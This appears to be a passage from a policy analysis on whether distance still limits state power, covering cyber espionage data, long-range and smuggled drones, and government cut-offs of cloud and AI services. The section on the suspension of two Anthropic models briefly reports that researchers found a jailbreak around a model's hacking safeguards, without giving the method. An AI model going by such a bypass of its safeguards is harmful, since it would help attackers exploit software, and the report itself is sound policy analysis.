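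Espionage is the hardest to count because it works best when nobody notices. Lindsay thought that the most sophisticated operations were the least likely to become public. If the most skilled agencies also operate farthest from home, the data will undercount distant operations in particular. Valeriano and Maness replied that they were measuring how hacking affects relations between states, and that an operation nobody detects has no such effect. That is a fair answer for their purposes, but anyone who wants to know how far states can reach needs to count undetected thefts too.

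A short formula shows how much these gaps could matter. Let R be the true number of regional incidents and D the true number of distant ones, and let *r* and *q* be the fractions of each that become public. Then

regional share of known incidents = R·r ÷ (R·r + D·q).

Suppose there are 100 regional incidents and 100 distant ones. If 60 per cent of the regional incidents become public but only 20 per cent of the distant ones do, 75 per cent of the known incidents are regional, although the true share is half. Now suppose there are 150 regional incidents and 50 distant ones, and 20 per cent of the regional incidents and 60 per cent of the distant ones become public. The known incidents are then evenly split, although three-quarters of all incidents are regional. Nobody knows the actual reporting rates, so these records can't give a reliable figure for the regional share.

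A broader dataset can fix some of this. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) records politically important cyber operations worldwide, and Harry and colleagues report that it contains more than 3,400 operations from 2000 to 2024. It doesn't require the attacker and victim to be rivals, so it avoids the most obvious source of bias towards neighbours. But it depends on public reporting, and Harry and colleagues think its emphasis on major states may lead it to under-represent criminals and hacktivists who act for governments. In its codebook, EuRepoC (2023) limits the data to incidents that affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the target's systems, and marks missing information as "not available". An analyst who drops every incident with an unknown attacker will therefore again be studying only attackers that someone was able and willing to name.

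### Is hacking hard at a distance, or are enemies just close?

If better data confirmed the regional pattern, one explanation could be that hacking is harder at a distance, perhaps because operators know less about faraway languages and systems. The pattern would then count against the capacity claim. But it could also arise because states hack the countries they already quarrel with, and neighbours have more to quarrel about. In that case, states may be able to hack any country equally well.

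There is currently more evidence that quarrels explain whom states hack. In 35 of the 42 links in version 1.5, the state that hacked a rival also confronted it physically, but only 35 of the 110 physical confrontations came with hacking. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues also found that campaigns often coincided with elections, wars and other political events. Iran broke into Albania's systems once it had a reason to, even though Albania is neither nearby nor a traditional rival.

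The overlap between hacking and physical hostility doesn't settle the question, because physical confrontation is also easier at short range. Hacking doesn't always follow physical conflict, either. In the same data, China hacked three rivals that it didn't confront physically. Some physical conflicts, such as the one between Venezuela and Colombia, were local and isolated, while hacking connected all 26 states involved in a single network, either directly or through a chain of rivals. That suggests hacking is less local than physical conflict, though a few globally active states could produce the same result by connecting regional clusters.

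Distance could still matter because of how hackers get in. The most common methods in the reports from 2014 to 2023 were infected documents and emails written for a particular victim, each appearing in about 54 campaigns a year. Software flaws came third, with about 39 a year. Writing a convincing email takes language skill and local knowledge, which hackers are more likely to have when the target is a neighbouring country.

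A third possibility is that states hack whoever has something worth taking. In *The Dynamics of Restraint*, a master's thesis based on version 2.0, Herrmann (2023) argues that states use cyber operations where these are most useful, mainly for controlling information and disrupting networks. That would help explain why the United States is such a frequent target, since it has many of the companies and military secrets that other governments want. It would also make an AI leader a target for distant states that have no other quarrel with it.

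To separate these explanations, researchers would need to include every pair of states, with or without known hacking, and estimate something like this:

log-odds that A hacks B in a given year = β₀ + β₁ × log(distance) + β₂ × quarrel + β₃ × A's skill + β₄ × value of B's secrets.

If β₁ stays clearly negative when the other factors are included, distant targets are less likely victims even when the quarrel and the prize are the same. Quarrels and prizes explain the pattern if β₁ falls to about zero. Geography did help to predict which rivals hacked each other between 2000 and 2014, but that fits either explanation unless the analysis also accounts for how much they had to fight over. Quarrels are also hard to measure, and if some of the friction between neighbours is missing from the data, β₁ will partly reflect it and overstate the effect of distance.

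Changes over time would be a clearer test, because quarrels begin and end while distances stay the same. If two neighbours settle a border dispute and the hacking stops, their nearness can't have been the main cause. Distance can't have been much of an obstacle if a faraway state starts hacking soon after a quarrel breaks out and does about as much damage as a neighbour would.

It would help even more to know how much effort operations take. A target that is harder to hack should require more people and more time, and attempts against it should fail more often. Public datasets provide little evidence of this because they mostly record successes. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues could calculate how long a campaign lasted from only 235 of their reports. The average was 137 days, but that measures how long activity was visible, not how long the hackers took to prepare. Leaked files can be more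 informative. Documents leaked in 2024 from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon included prices for work against particular foreign governments. With enough such prices, researchers could check whether hacking faraway ministries costs more than hacking nearby ones.

Language models have made it much easier to write a believable email in a foreign language. If language barriers were what kept hackers focused on nearby countries, the share of distant targets should have risen since about 2023. Version 2.0 of the dyadic dataset ends in 2020, too early to test this. EuRepoC's data continue to 2024, and the Maryland database, which has events into 2026, could show whether the share rose if researchers separate state attacks from crime and account for the change of sources in 2025.

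## Do autonomous weapons remove the cost of range?

Unlike malicious code, a drone carrying explosives has to fly to its target. Autonomy lets it do so without a crew or continuous instructions from home, and both changes make distant attacks easier. The drone still has to carry fuel, which leaves less weight for explosives, and get past any defences along the route.

### Flying without a pilot or a radio link

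Leaving out the pilot saves some weight, but it extends an aircraft's reach mainly because the aircraft doesn't have to come back. A crewed bomber that can fly 2,000 km can only attack targets about 1,000 km away, because it needs half its fuel to get home. A one-way drone with the same range can attack targets 2,000 km away. This advantage is much older than AI, since Germany fired pilotless V-1 flying bombs at London in 1944.

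A drone that someone steers by radio has a shorter reach, because the curve of the earth blocks the signal. The maximum distance is roughly

link distance in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the drone and the operator's antenna in metres. A drone flying at 100 m loses contact with a 10 m mast after about 54 km. To go farther, the operator needs a relay, a mobile phone network or a satellite. The United States has satellites, and its pilots in Nevada were flying armed drones over Afghanistan more than twenty years ago. Doing without the link therefore helps poorer states more than it helps the United States.

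Iran's Shahed-136, the best-known cheap long-range drone, can fly without a link to an operator. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and it steers by satellite navigation and its own motion sensors. This works against a fixed target such as a refinery, but to hit a lorry that has driven away, the drone needs a human operator or onboard software that can recognise the target.

Distant powers may gain more from not risking a crew. In 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Military's Real Foe*, Patrick Hulme and Erik Gartzke argue that the United States could deliver enormous force in Vietnam but lost because its public lacked resolve. Weapons that spare the attacker's soldiers could make such a war easier to sustain, which would weaken the loss-of-interest gradient. The CIA carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, and the American public probably would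 not have tolerated losing pilots there for fourteen years.

### Fuel or explosives

Engineers estimate how far an aircraft can fly with the Breguet range equation, which Aerodynamics for Students' *Aircraft Performance* gives in this form:

R = (V ÷ c) × (L ÷ D) × ln(Wᵢ ÷ W_f)

R is the range, V the speed, and c the weight of fuel the engine burns per hour for each unit of thrust. L ÷ D is the ratio of lift to drag, Wᵢ is the weight at take-off, W_f is the weight once the fuel has gone, and ln is the natural logarithm. An aircraft flies farther with a more efficient engine, more efficient wings or more fuel, but each extra kilogram of fuel adds less range than the one before, because the aircraft burns some of its fuel to carry the rest. *Brequet Range Equation* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2002) shows that in level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so a heavier aircraft needs more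 thrust and burns fuel faster.

If fuel makes up 20 per cent of a drone's take-off weight, Wᵢ ÷ W_f is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Doubling the range requires doubling the logarithm of this ratio, which means squaring the ratio to 1.5625. The drone must then finish at 64 per cent of its take-off weight, with fuel making up the other 36 per cent. The table applies this to an imaginary drone that weighs 200 kg at take-off, including 100 kg for the frame and engine.

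| Range | Fuel | Left for explosives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 kg | 60 kg |
| Twice as far | 72 kg | 28 kg |
| Three times as far | 98 kg | 2 kg |
| Four times as far | 118 kg | Nothing; the drone is 18 kg too heavy |

The equation is for jets. For a propeller drone like the Shahed, the terms before the logarithm are different, but the trade between fuel and payload is the same. Ukrainian analysts estimated that a Russian version of the Shahed with a 90 kg warhead, instead of the usual 50 kg, had only about half the range.

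The equation also assumes still air. A 40 km/h headwind cuts the range of a drone flying at 180 km/h by 22 per cent, but that of a jet flying at 900 km/h by only 4 per cent.

Designers can exceed the limits in the table by building a larger aircraft with better wings and engines, but it would no longer be cheap. The American Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, can fly more than 20,000 km, but it costs well over 100 million dollars and carries sensors instead of bombs. It also isn't hard to hit, and Iran shot one down in 2019.

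### Two days in the air

A Shahed flies at about 180 km/h, so the time it gives the defender depends heavily on distance.

| Distance to target | Drone at 180 km/h | Jet at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 1 h 40 min | 20 min |
| 2,000 km | 11 h 7 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 8,000 km | 44 h 27 min | 8 h 53 min |

The 8,000 km row is hypothetical for the Shahed, which can't fly nearly that far. Even if it could, the target might have moved by the time it arrived. A ship travelling at 30 km/h can be anywhere within 50 km of its starting point when a drone arrives from 300 km away, and anywhere within about 1,330 km when one arrives from 8,000 km away. The area to search is roughly 700 times as large. Satellites could send the drone updates on the ship's position, but the drone would then need a communications link again.

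A long flight over hostile territory also gives the defender more chances to shoot. Suppose that a drone has a 10 per cent chance of being lost in each 100 km of defended airspace. On average, 81 per cent of drones would survive 200 km, 35 per cent would survive 1,000 km, and 12 per cent would survive 2,000 km. The risk depends on how much of the route is defended, so a long approach over empty sea may add little to it.

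### The drone campaigns against Ukraine and the Gulf

Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones between the start of the 2026 war and the ceasefire of 7 April, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. Russia launched more than 10,000 at Ukraine over nearly the same period. Defenders stopped about 90 per cent of the drones in each campaign, so roughly 440 of Iran's and 1,000 of Russia's got through.

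The Washington Institute judges that Iran nevertheless had a larger strategic effect, and in weeks rather than years. Iran's drones and missiles cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 per cent and stopped commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The institute attributes this to the Gulf's compact geography, which puts important targets only 100 to 300 km from Iranian launch sites. Proximity can't be the whole explanation, because many Ukrainian cities are just as close to Russia. The Gulf also supplies much of the world's oil and gas, so a few hits there can move prices everywhere.

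Iran's choice of targets is better evidence that distance matters. Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran’s missiles and drones* (2026) reports an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, of the first weeks of the war. Iran fired 83 per cent of its missiles and drones at the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which had not taken part in the attack on Iran. It fired 17 per cent at Israel, which had attacked Iran and is about 1,000 km away at the nearest point.

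The United Arab Emirates (UAE), just across the Gulf from Iran, suffered most. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 1,422 drones and 246 missiles there in the first eight days of March. Drones made up 71 per cent of the attacks CSIS recorded in the region. By the time large-scale attacks ended in April, the UAE's total had reached 2,256 drones and 563 missiles, according to the Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states*.

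Iran had reasons besides nearness to attack these countries. Most of them host American forces, and their oil industries gave Iran a way to put pressure on Washington. But it chose these targets partly because it couldn't bomb the United States itself. A country with drones can punish its neighbours for what a distant power has done.

Some fighting continued after April. In June the GCC's top official said Gulf states had intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). The conflict monitor ACLED found that attacks on the UAE had decreased since the ceasefire, following direct negotiations with Iran.

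Drones can reach distant targets, but attackers can send far more of them against closer ones. In October 2025, Ukrainian drones reached an oil refinery at Tyumen in Siberia, about 2,000 km from Ukraine. Local officials said they had stopped three drones and the refinery was still working. In one night the previous month, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, which reported stopping 747 of them.

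### How cheap are cheap drones?

The best argument that drones have lowered the cost of range is their price. The air-power analyst Kelly Grieco, quoted in Middle East Eye, estimates that a Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 and a ballistic missile $1 million to $2 million. Long range used to be a luxury, but now a fairly poor state can buy thousands of weapons that fly 1,000 km or more.

The saving is smaller if we count the drones that never arrive. If a Shahed costs 35,000 dollars and defenders stop nine out of ten, the attacker spends 350,000 dollars for each one that gets through. Each carries a warhead of about 50 kg, so the attacker pays about 7,000 dollars per kilogram delivered. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about 3.5 million dollars and carries about 450 kg, or roughly 7,800 dollars per kilogram if every missile arrives.

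A small warhead can still ruin a radar or a fuel tank if it hits the right place, and the drones that defenders shoot down still use up their ammunition. CSIS estimates that a Patriot interceptor missile costs about 4 million dollars, so using one to stop a Shahed is ruinously expensive. Ukraine now uses interceptor drones that cost 2,000 to 4,000 dollars, and its officials say the country built more than 100,000 of them in 2025. CSIS recommends giving interceptors onboard AI to help them recognise targets and navigate through jamming, so autonomy will help defenders too.

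The American air campaign against Iran also shows what range costs. Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* describes how the United States began with long-range missiles, including the Tomahawk. Once it had broken Iran's air defences, its aircraft could fly close and drop guided bombs that cost less than 100,000 dollars each. Firing from a safe distance had cost at least 35 times as much per shot, although the price of a bomb doesn't include the aircraft that drops it.

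### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers in June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small, short-range quadcopters. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is about 4,300 km from Ukraine. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which lorries carried close to the bases. The SBU then opened the roofs by remote control and the drones flew out.

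President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones and took more than a year and a half to prepare. The drones hit aircraft at Belaya and at Olenya in the Arctic, and Ukraine said it had also targeted two bases nearer Moscow. An attack on a fifth base, in Russia's far east, failed when the lorry caught fire. Ukraine said that 41 aircraft were hit, but American officials told Reuters that the number was about 20, of which about 10 were destroyed. Even on the lower estimate this was a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds most of these bombers.

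A Shahed-type drone would have needed about 24 hours to fly from Ukraine to Belaya, most of it over Russia, and couldn't have carried enough fuel. Ukraine instead launched from within a few kilometres of the target, avoiding the long flight, the fuel it would have required and nearly all the air defences.

The lorries did more to overcome distance than the drones' autonomous software did. According to the SBU, its operators controlled the drones from far away over Russian mobile phone networks, and the software took over along a planned route if a drone lost its signal.

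The operation avoided the difficulty of striking from long range, but the SBU had to get close unnoticed. It needed people in Russia who could rent premises, assemble the cabins and hire drivers without attracting attention. This was easier for Ukraine than it would be for most states farther away, because many Ukrainians speak Russian and know the country well. The same advantages of language and local knowledge help hackers who target a neighbour.

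A common border isn't essential, though. Less than two weeks later, Israel opened its attack on Iran with the help of drones that its intelligence service, Mossad, had smuggled into the country. The two countries share no border, but Mossad had spent many years building networks of agents in Iran.

Hidden weapons are also difficult to keep hidden. Suppose a state has five lorries in place and each has a 3 per cent chance of discovery in any week. The chance that all five stay hidden for *w* weeks is

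0.97^(5w).

That is 54 per cent after four weeks but only about 0.04 per cent after a year, so the method suits a single surprise attack better than a permanent threat. Like a cyber attack, it also works poorly as a threat, because a government that reveals its hidden drones will soon lose them.

Militaries have looked for places to leave equipment where it is less likely to be found. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme to develop containers that could lie on the deep ocean floor for years and then release drones on command. Autonomy matters more for such a system because no crew could wait there. But somebody has to put the containers in place, their batteries have to last, and commands have to reach them through kilometres of water.

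### Do drones help neighbours more than distant powers?

Russia and Ukraine both build millions of small drones a year, most of which can fly only a few tens of kilometres. They can make a border deadly but can't threaten anyone across an ocean unless somebody carries them there.

In Boulding's model, this could make distance more important. In the earlier example, an attacker with a strength of 100 delivers 95 units at 500 km and 20 at 8,000 km, against a defender with 40. Suppose each side now adds 20 units of cheap drones that work only within 1,000 km of their base.

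| | Attacker | Defender | Attacker ÷ defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km away, before drones | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
| 500 km away, with drones | 115 | 60 | 1.9 |
| 8,000 km away, before drones | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 km away, with drones | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 8,000 km away, with the attacker's drones on ships near the defender | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |

If the attacker's drones stay at home, the defender is safer than before at either distance, and the threat from the distant attacker falls by a larger proportion. A neighbour remains far more dangerous than a distant state. The last row shows the opposite result for distance, because an attacker that can bring its drones close becomes more dangerous than it was without them.

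China's missiles already make it harder for American forces to reach Taiwan. Hulme and Gartzke quote an American admiral who thought China and the United States had roughly equal power near China's shores, but also mention scholars who think the effect of these weapons has been exaggerated. Cheap drones should add to the difficulty, since Taiwan and China can both launch them from land while the United States has to bring its own across the Pacific.

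### What a rich distant power can do

The United States didn't need autonomous weapons to reach Iran. In June 2025, seven crewed bombers flew about 18 hours from Missouri to drop 14 very large bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. More than 125 aircraft took part, including refuelling tankers and fighter escorts. Park reports that American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, and none of Iran's neighbours could have matched that.

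For a campaign of this size, the United States also relied on ships and bases in the region. Those bases came under fire, and CSIS notes that parts of the American naval headquarters in Bahrain were reportedly hit in the first barrage. McCallion similarly warns that American forces in Okinawa, Japan, could become an early target in a war with China. A nearby base puts each side within closer range of the other, and the host country may suffer much of the damage.

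Uncrewed systems could let the United States keep weapons near an adversary while putting fewer people at risk. In December 2025, it set up a squadron in the Middle East equipped with LUCAS, a drone modelled on Iran's Shahed that costs about 35,000 dollars, and test-launched one from a warship in the Gulf. The United States still had to bring the drones within range of Iran.

The Pentagon plans to buy and use such weapons on a much larger scale. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, since no single type of drone wins wars. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command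 to begin operating. The command's approved mission is to build affordable uncrewed weapons in quantity while "winning the cost exchange".

That mission would increase American offensive capability (O in Walt's terms), but it may do little to reduce the effect of distance, because large numbers of short-range drones would mainly strengthen American forces that are already near an enemy. To judge whether the command will extend American reach, it would help to know how much it spends on uncrewed ships, long-range aircraft and launchers overseas. The plan still needs legislation, although according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

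International rules could bring back one of the costs that autonomy removes. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 states in the underlying convention couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) adds that experts have two years to prepare the text.

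If the rules eventually required a person to supervise every attack, a long-range drone would need a reliable link all the way to its target. The United States and China could provide one by satellite more easily than most countries. Such a rule would limit the long-range capabilities of states without good satellites but leave an AI leader's reach largely intact.

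## Can a distant state do harm by cutting off cloud services or AI models?

A government can also harm another country by ordering its own companies to stop supplying that country with email, storage or AI. The order takes no more effort when the customer is on another continent.

### How a cut-off works

A cut-off has four steps:

1. A government has legal authority over a company, usually because the company is based in its territory.
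2. The company runs a service on its own computers that people abroad use every day, such as email, data storage or an AI model.
3. The government orders the company to stop serving some or all of these people, and threatens penalties if it refuses.
4. The company blocks their accounts, often within hours.

A cutoff works because customers rent the service. A program that runs on a customer's own computers usually keeps working after a dispute with its maker, at least until it needs an update.

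A government can also have authority over a company based elsewhere. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large share, days after the European Union (EU) imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara complained that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft soon restored the services. The EU had no authority over Nayara's offices in India, but Microsoft has a large European business to protect.

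Storing data at home gives little protection if a foreign company controls it. In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft challenged the demand up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the case in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that companies like Microsoft control, wherever they store it.

### Weaponized interdependence

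The usual name for this kind of power, "weaponized interdependence", comes from a paper by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). In many networks, newcomers join whatever most others already use, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. They argue that a state can use a hub as a weapon if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that authority.

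A state that controls a network hub can read the information passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, puts more weight on bargaining, in which an actor uses its position in a network to gain an advantage over others.

One of Farrell and Newman's cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. It could demand them partly because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012, after pressure from Washington, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions, and Iran had great difficulty getting paid for its oil.

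In their other case, the internet, the United States had jurisdiction over the biggest companies and used them for surveillance, but it lacked the domestic institutions to shut other countries out. If they were right about 2019, a state's power to cut off foreigners can grow when its laws or political habits change, even if its technology and market share stay the same.

None of these conditions depends on distance. Canada has jurisdiction over Cohere, its best-known AI company, but few countries would suffer much if Cohere stopped serving them. The United States can do far more harm this way because so many countries buy from its companies. The EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside its borders, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). A country can therefore be badly exposed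 to a supplier across an ocean even if its neighbours cannot put this kind of pressure on it at all.

AI models fit the theory less well than payment messages do. A bank can't leave SWIFT on its own because the banks it deals with still use it, whereas a ministry can change its AI model without anyone else having to switch. A few companies dominate AI mainly because the best models are so expensive to build, and that gives them less power over customers who would accept a slightly worse model.

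### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the company's measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC". His statement covers the court as a whole and leaves open what happened to Khan's own account. Techzine reports that Microsoft was in contact with the ICC while the account was being disconnected.

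It is still unclear who decided to end Khan's email service. Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft director, told a British parliamentary committee that the ICC had made the decision. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company later asked to change that evidence.

The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to provide services to Khan. According to Milward, Microsoft, the court and the US government were discussing what to do about him. Even if someone at the court closed his account, they probably did so because of a decision made in Washington, about 6,000 km away. The immediate damage was slight because Khan found another provider, but the episode made many Europeans wonder what would happen if the sanctions covered a whole institution.

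Microsoft has also withdrawn services from a foreign government body by its own choice. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations published in *The Guardian*. A ministry that depends on a foreign supplier therefore has to worry about the supplier's decisions as well as those of the supplier's government.

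### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both were built on the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive use.

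Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government found out on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

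On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5.21 pm Washington time. By 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline.

The letter required a licence to supply the models to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. American officials treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export", so the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice. It therefore disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

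The order applied equally to nearby and distant foreigners. A user in Windsor, Ontario, just across the river from Detroit, lost access to Fable as completely as one in Sydney. This is one of the clearest cases of distance having no effect on a state's ability to cause disruption.

Anthropic said that the letter did not detail the government's security concern, but the company understood that the jailbreak was the cause. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" would use the models. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

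Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws. It later tested other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws and reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. If Anthropic is right, blocking Fable kept little from China that it didn't already have, though the government may also have feared that someone would find a worse jailbreak.

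The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. But an official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. Another said that officials had imposed the controls only after "begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Even by that account, Anthropic had only hours of warning, and foreign customers had none.

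The legal basis was also disputed. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an expert told Reuters that it had never used this power before. Other specialists pointed out that Anthropic doesn't ship its models abroad but lets users send requests to its servers, and that export rules don't cover this remote access. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic obeyed it anyway and then negotiated, so weak legal authority doesn't protect foreign users much if the company is afraid to test it.

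Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also caused more refusals of harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and more help with research. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

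### What Macron and Modi said

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for lunch on the last day.

Newsday (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist". He asked Trump not to keep the best models for the United States, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned access off like a light switch. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

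The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Stargardter (2026) reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress within weeks.

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, didn't mention the suspension. In his speech, published on his office's website, PMINDIA, he called for "broad and inclusive" access to AI that can help protect computer systems. He argued that democracies needed such models to defend their critical infrastructure, and that no country could be secure online unless all were.

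Macron and Modi were both asking for more access to American AI, whereas a government that fears a neighbour's tanks wants them kept away. The danger in June was that the supplier would withdraw, which is closer to the old worry that a distant protector won't come to help.

### Did the suspension prove that there is a kill switch?

Many Europeans thought it could, and for years had used "kill switch" to mean an American ability to disable foreign countries' technology at will. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the order had confirmed this fear. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told him that the need for technological independence "was never abstract". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal.

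In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argued that these fears were overblown. In his view, the order was a "kneejerk response" to an alleged jailbreak, and officials used export controls because they had no other tool. He added that Washington could coerce its allies in ways that hurt its most profitable companies less.

The details support Reiners on motive. Coercion normally comes with a demand, and the Trump administration asked nothing of France or Britain in return for restoring Fable. It made its demands of Anthropic. The two had been feuding since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order also cut off American users, which is hard to explain if the aim was to pressure Europeans.

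The Europeans have a stronger case about America's capacity than about its motive. The American government showed that it could make a leading AI model unavailable to every foreign user in one evening. A future president who did want something from an ally would know that the method works. The order was clumsy partly because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. A company that checked its users' identities could cut off one country and keep serving everyone else.

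A more selective cut-off had happened a few weeks earlier. Herrera and Nolan report that the government asked Anthropic to end one foreign telecommunications company's access to an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to it. Other news reports suggested that the customer was South Korea's SK Telecom, which officials suspected of links to China. SK Telecom said there was no basis for this.

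That request affected one company and caused no wider outage, so it weakens Reiners's argument that cutting off service is too self-destructive to be useful. His argument applies well to a ban on all foreigners, but a government that quietly asks for one account to be closed does itself almost no harm, and other governments may never hear about it.

Reiners himself found Europe's reaction understandable. He reports that when Roberto Viola, the EU's top digital official, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, his first request was for access to American chips and models. Viola came home without any guarantees.

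### Have American controls tightened since?

Reiners also wrote in October that controls on the most advanced models had "only tightened" since the G7 discussed trusted partners. His source is a report on the original June order, which came before that discussion. The Commerce Department lifted the order thirteen days after the discussion, so access to Fable 5 became easier.

Some evidence supports him. When the controls ended, Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Requests like this may matter more than formal controls and are harder to count.

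The United States tightened its rules more clearly a month after Reiners wrote, but the change applied to computing power. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips (BIS (2026)). It took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo.

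The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. It exempts some American-owned companies. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia faces restrictions because of where its headquarters are, while an American company there may be exempt.

This doesn't restrict who may use an AI model, so it only partly supports Reiners's claim. But it does affect countries that want to run their own models, because they need somewhere to run them.

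### What a cut-off costs

The harm depends mostly on how quickly users can find a replacement and how good it is. Suppose a service is worth *v* a day to a country, and its users need *r* days to switch to a substitute that is *q* times as good, where *q* is between 0 and 1. If the cut-off lasts *t* days, and *t* is longer than *r*, then

loss = v × [r + (1 − q)(t − r)].

If the service returns before the users have switched, the loss is v × t. Distance doesn't appear in either expression.

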